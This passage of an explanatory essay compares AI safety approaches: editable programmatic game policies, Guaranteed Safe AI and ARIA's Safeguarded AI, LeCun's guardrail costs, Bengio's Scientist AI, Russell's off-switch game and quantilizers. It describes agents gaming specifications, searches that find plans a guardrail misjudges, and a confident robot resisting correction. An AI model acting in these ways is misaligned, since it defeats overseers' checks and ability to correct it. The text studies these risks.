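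Delfosse and colleagues retrained the agent without the opponent in its list of objects, and the new agent could play both versions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a quicker repair, using a method that turns a trained agent into a short Python program. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height, which the researchers replaced with the ball's height. Without retraining, the program played as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball.

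A similar edit corrected a case of specification gaming. The manual for the game Seaquest tells players to rescue divers, but the agent's reward came from killing enemies, so both the network and the readable program left the divers underwater. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the readable program that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, and the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

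These studies offer only a limited alternative to neural networks, because in both a network learned to play first and the researchers then fitted a tree to its choices. Software read the names and positions of the objects from the game's memory. The results support translating a trained network into a program when the objects already have names, but they don't support doing without the network.

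The translation also has limits. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but not on Tennis. They also failed to control two simulated robots that hop or walk. A larger tree may imitate a network more closely, but Kohler and colleagues note that people can't work through a tree with too many rules. In Ms. Pac-Man, the list of objects may leave out the walls of the maze.

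### Grown systems and written ones

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them. The engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not what the adjusted weights do, so they can't tell what the finished system will pursue.

This description fits large networks, but it also fits GenProg's patches and Ofria's organisms, which nobody designed. People could work out what those programs were doing because they were short. Growing a system rather than designing it makes surprises likely in any kind of model, and size makes them hard to find. Switching to another kind of model would therefore help only if a readable system could match a large network's performance without becoming just as large and tangled.

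Defenders of neural networks doubt that another kind of model could be as capable. Every intelligent animal we know of has a brain made of vast numbers of simple connected units. Researchers also spent decades writing specialized programs for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks overtook those programs within a few years.

The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, because evolution works by small changes to what already exists. Animals evolved legs rather than wheels, even though wheels work better on roads. The history of software is stronger evidence, though it has exceptions. Stockfish, for example, played chess better than any human while it still used a handwritten formula, which a neural network later replaced. But chess has a small board and exact rules, and nobody has written a comparable formula for holding a conversation.

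Another argument for readable systems is that if researchers can work out the algorithm inside a trained network, a readable version of it must exist, and somebody could in principle have written it directly. But the algorithm may be much harder to find that way. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off for a given input, and any such network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Its tree could therefore need more branches than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a method that builds trees directly might never find it.

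Networks might also write the readable replacement themselves. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann observes that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months. This makes a very large readable system more plausible than it was a few years ago, but it also means the system could grow much faster than people can read it.

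### Whether names make a model readable

A model that could discuss any subject people write about would have to represent an enormous number of facts and exceptions. If that is the main reason language models are hard to understand, a logical system with the same knowledge would be hard to understand too.

John Wentworth takes this further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The essay's example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram seem easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The model would make the same calculations if the labels were random strings, and the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect somebody's sleep. Checking whether a part labelled "tree" responds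 to trees takes the same kind of work as checking a unit in a neural network. Wentworth adds that labels can hide how little we understand a model, which is at least obvious with a neural network.

The Pong programs, for example, were easy to correct because a test used the name `Enemy.y`, which came from the software that read the game's memory. If the test had used "variable 17" instead, the researchers would first have had to find out what that variable represented.

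One reply to the essay is that the number of parts matters as well as their names. A probability model that needs five unlabelled numbers for a job is clearly easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. Another reply is that large programs such as game engines are useful and fairly easy to work with even though no single person understands all of them. But people decided what each part of a game engine was for before they built it, and they labelled it to match. Nobody did this for the parts of a learned model of the same size, whether it is made of rules or weights.

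Wentworth's argument is therefore convincing for large learned models and much less so for small or handwritten ones. All four premises hold for a system like the pneumonia model, which has 46 named features and curves that doctors can check. There is no evidence yet that all four hold for a general-purpose system.

One compromise is to keep the system's goals in a separate, readable part, even if its knowledge stays hard to read. People might then be able to check the goals without understanding all of the knowledge.

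### Proposals that change another part

Several well-known safety proposals leave the model class mostly alone and change the objective, the search or the system's reach.

| Proposal | Main change | Still uses neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Reach: an action needs a proof before it goes ahead | Yes |
| Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI | Objective: the system applies written costs to each decision | Yes |
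| Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | Reach: the system makes predictions and takes no actions | Yes |
| Stuart Russell's assistance approach | Objective: the system is unsure what people want | It can |
| Jessica Taylor's quantilizers | Search: the system doesn't pick the highest score | It can |

### Proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. A neural network may propose an action or a controller, but the verifier must prove that the proposal meets the specification, or that the chance of breaking it is below some limit.

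Suppose a controller fills a tank that overflows above a level of 100. In the model, the pump adds at most 5 units per step and runs only when the level is 85 or lower. If the level starts at or below 90, it never rises above 90. From 85 or lower, one step can raise it to at most 90, and above 85 the pump is off. The verifier has to check only these two cases to prove that the tank in the model never overflows, no matter how many steps the controller runs. A network can do the hard work of finding such an argument, while a small, trusted program checks it.

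The strongest objection is that the proof applies to the model of the tank, not the tank itself. If a storm adds 20 units when the level is 84, the tank overflows even though the proof is still valid. A faulty specification causes the same problem, as it did with the controllers that satisfied their specifications by making the assumptions false. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully.

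Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas described here, has changed course. *Safeguarded AI*, from the British government funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their actions.

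In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

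The narrower aim suits the method because a firewall, one of Dalrymple's suggested examples, has a much clearer specification than the safety of a city. Dalrymple also argues that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. The trusted checker has to be out of the AI's reach, like the protected layer in EURISKO, but even then it can enforce only what the specification includes. If the specification requires only that a sorting program's output always be in order, the checker would accept a program that returns an empty list, as GenProg's did.

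### Costs that apply to every decision

In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed an AI that plans by searching. It has a learned model that predicts what each possible sequence of actions would lead to, and a cost module that scores the predictions. The system looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ with the lowest total of

task cost + guardrail costs

The guardrail costs might penalize going near a person while holding a knife. Because the system applies these costs each time it plans, engineers could change them without retraining everything else. Such an agent would also be less likely to confuse "go right" with "get the coin", provided its cost depended on the coin.

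But this design applies a strong search directly to an objective that someone has written, which is how Dantzig's diet came to include 500 gallons of vinegar. If the guardrails are penalties, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them. If they are absolute limits, the search will still consider plans that do harm in ways the limits don't cover. The prediction model is also a learned network, so the search may settle on a plan whose predicted result is wrong, as happened with the carbon simulation.

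Parts of the design work on simple tasks. In 2025 researchers at Meta used a learned prediction model called V-JEPA 2 to plan a robot arm's movements, including picking up and placing objects. LeCun left Meta around the end of that year and founded a company to develop the approach. A robot arm moving a cup can affect little around it, so its success is little evidence about whether written cost functions would be safe in a system that could act on the internet.

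### A predictor without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. It would generate possible theories of the world, weigh them by how well they fit the evidence, and answer questions by averaging their predictions. It could serve as a guardrail on a separate AI agent, blocking any action too likely to cause harm.

Averaging makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance of harm. A system that trusted the likelier theory would allow the action. The weighted average chance of harm is 2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block it.

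The main difficulty is that people won't keep a predictor separate from action for long. A user can ask which action would work best, carry it out, report the result and ask again, and together the user and the predictor form an agent. If Gwern's argument about tools is right, many users would want this. A predictor used as a guardrail becomes part of the objective that another system optimizes. An agent that tries thousands of plans may find one whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as a search can find small changes that fool an image classifier.

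Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system. The system has been a research project, while the most widely used commercial models increasingly act as agents.

### An objective the machine is unsure about

Russell proposes that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain about what they are. The machine would treat what people do and say, including an attempt to switch it off, as evidence about those preferences.

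Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others studied a simple version called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows only good actions, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch enabled.

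The result depends on how reliable the owner is. If the owner makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, waiting is worth 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, which still beats acting. At 40%, waiting is worth 2, no more than acting. Waiting also loses its advantage if the robot becomes certain that the action is good. This leads to the strongest objection, that a robot that has learned all it can from its owner has no further reason to defer. If it began with a wrong idea of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, it could become confident of the wrong objective and resist correction.

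Researchers have mostly studied the approach in theory and in small simulations. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley extended it to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helped build a house without being told the design. The assistant could work out the goal partly because the house had a definite plan, whereas people's preferences about their own lives are often unsettled or conflict with other people's.

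### A search that stops short of the top

Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, is designed to weaken the search. It starts from a distribution of actions that are usually safe, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the original distribution, so if actions from that distribution cause an average harm of *h*, the quantilizer's average harm is at most *h*/*q*. This bound holds however wrong the score is, even when its errors are heavy-tailed.

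In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds thousands of points to its score. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% keeps these faulty candidates, but they make up only a tenth of the group it picks from. Its choice has an expected true value of about 1.7, compared with about zero for the best-scoring of 10,000 candidates. With *q* = 0.1%, the quantilizer keeps only the faulty candidates and does no better than picking the best-scoring candidate.

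The designer therefore has to choose *q* without knowing how common the faults are, and needs a starting distribution safe enough for the bound to be useful. If one human-like action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% could choose a disaster as often as once in 10,000 decisions, which is far too often for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. A quantilizer also can't find a solution that people would almost never think of, so its users will be tempted to lower *q*.

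Quantilizers remain mainly a theoretical proposal, although common methods have a similar effect. For example, choosing the best of *n* answers from a language model makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before. That limit isn't enough on its own, since true quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments when *n* became large.

### What switching would cost

The loss of capability varies with the problem. In the pneumonia study, logistic regression was much less accurate than the network on one group of patients, and less accurate predictions can also lead to deaths. The later readable model closed most or all of that gap where the comparison was possible. The game-playing programs performed comparably in Pong but worse in Tennis. Some networks are trained with most of their connections removed so that people can trace the rest. This training has taken perhaps 100 to 1,000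 times as much computation to match an ordinary network's performance, though the method's developers expect to reduce that.

Companies would find it hard to accept even a moderately weaker model, because they would lose customers to competitors that didn't switch, and the dangerous systems would still be in use. Safeguarded AI ran into a version of this problem when general-purpose models overtook the specialized systems it had planned to fund. ARIA also writes that it had hoped the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but the spread of powerful models proved it wrong. A check added to existing networks is easier to adopt than a replacement for them, although a slow check also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

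Switching would also give up language models' grasp of what an instruction is for, which planners and proof checkers lack. But the two kinds of system can work together. Ammann's plan includes tools for people and AI systems to write specifications together and search them for hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. A language model asked to review the specification "the output must be in order" could point out that an empty list would satisfy it, and suggest adding that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. A person would still have to check the suggestion, but it is one readable line, and the proof could then guarantee that it holds for every list.
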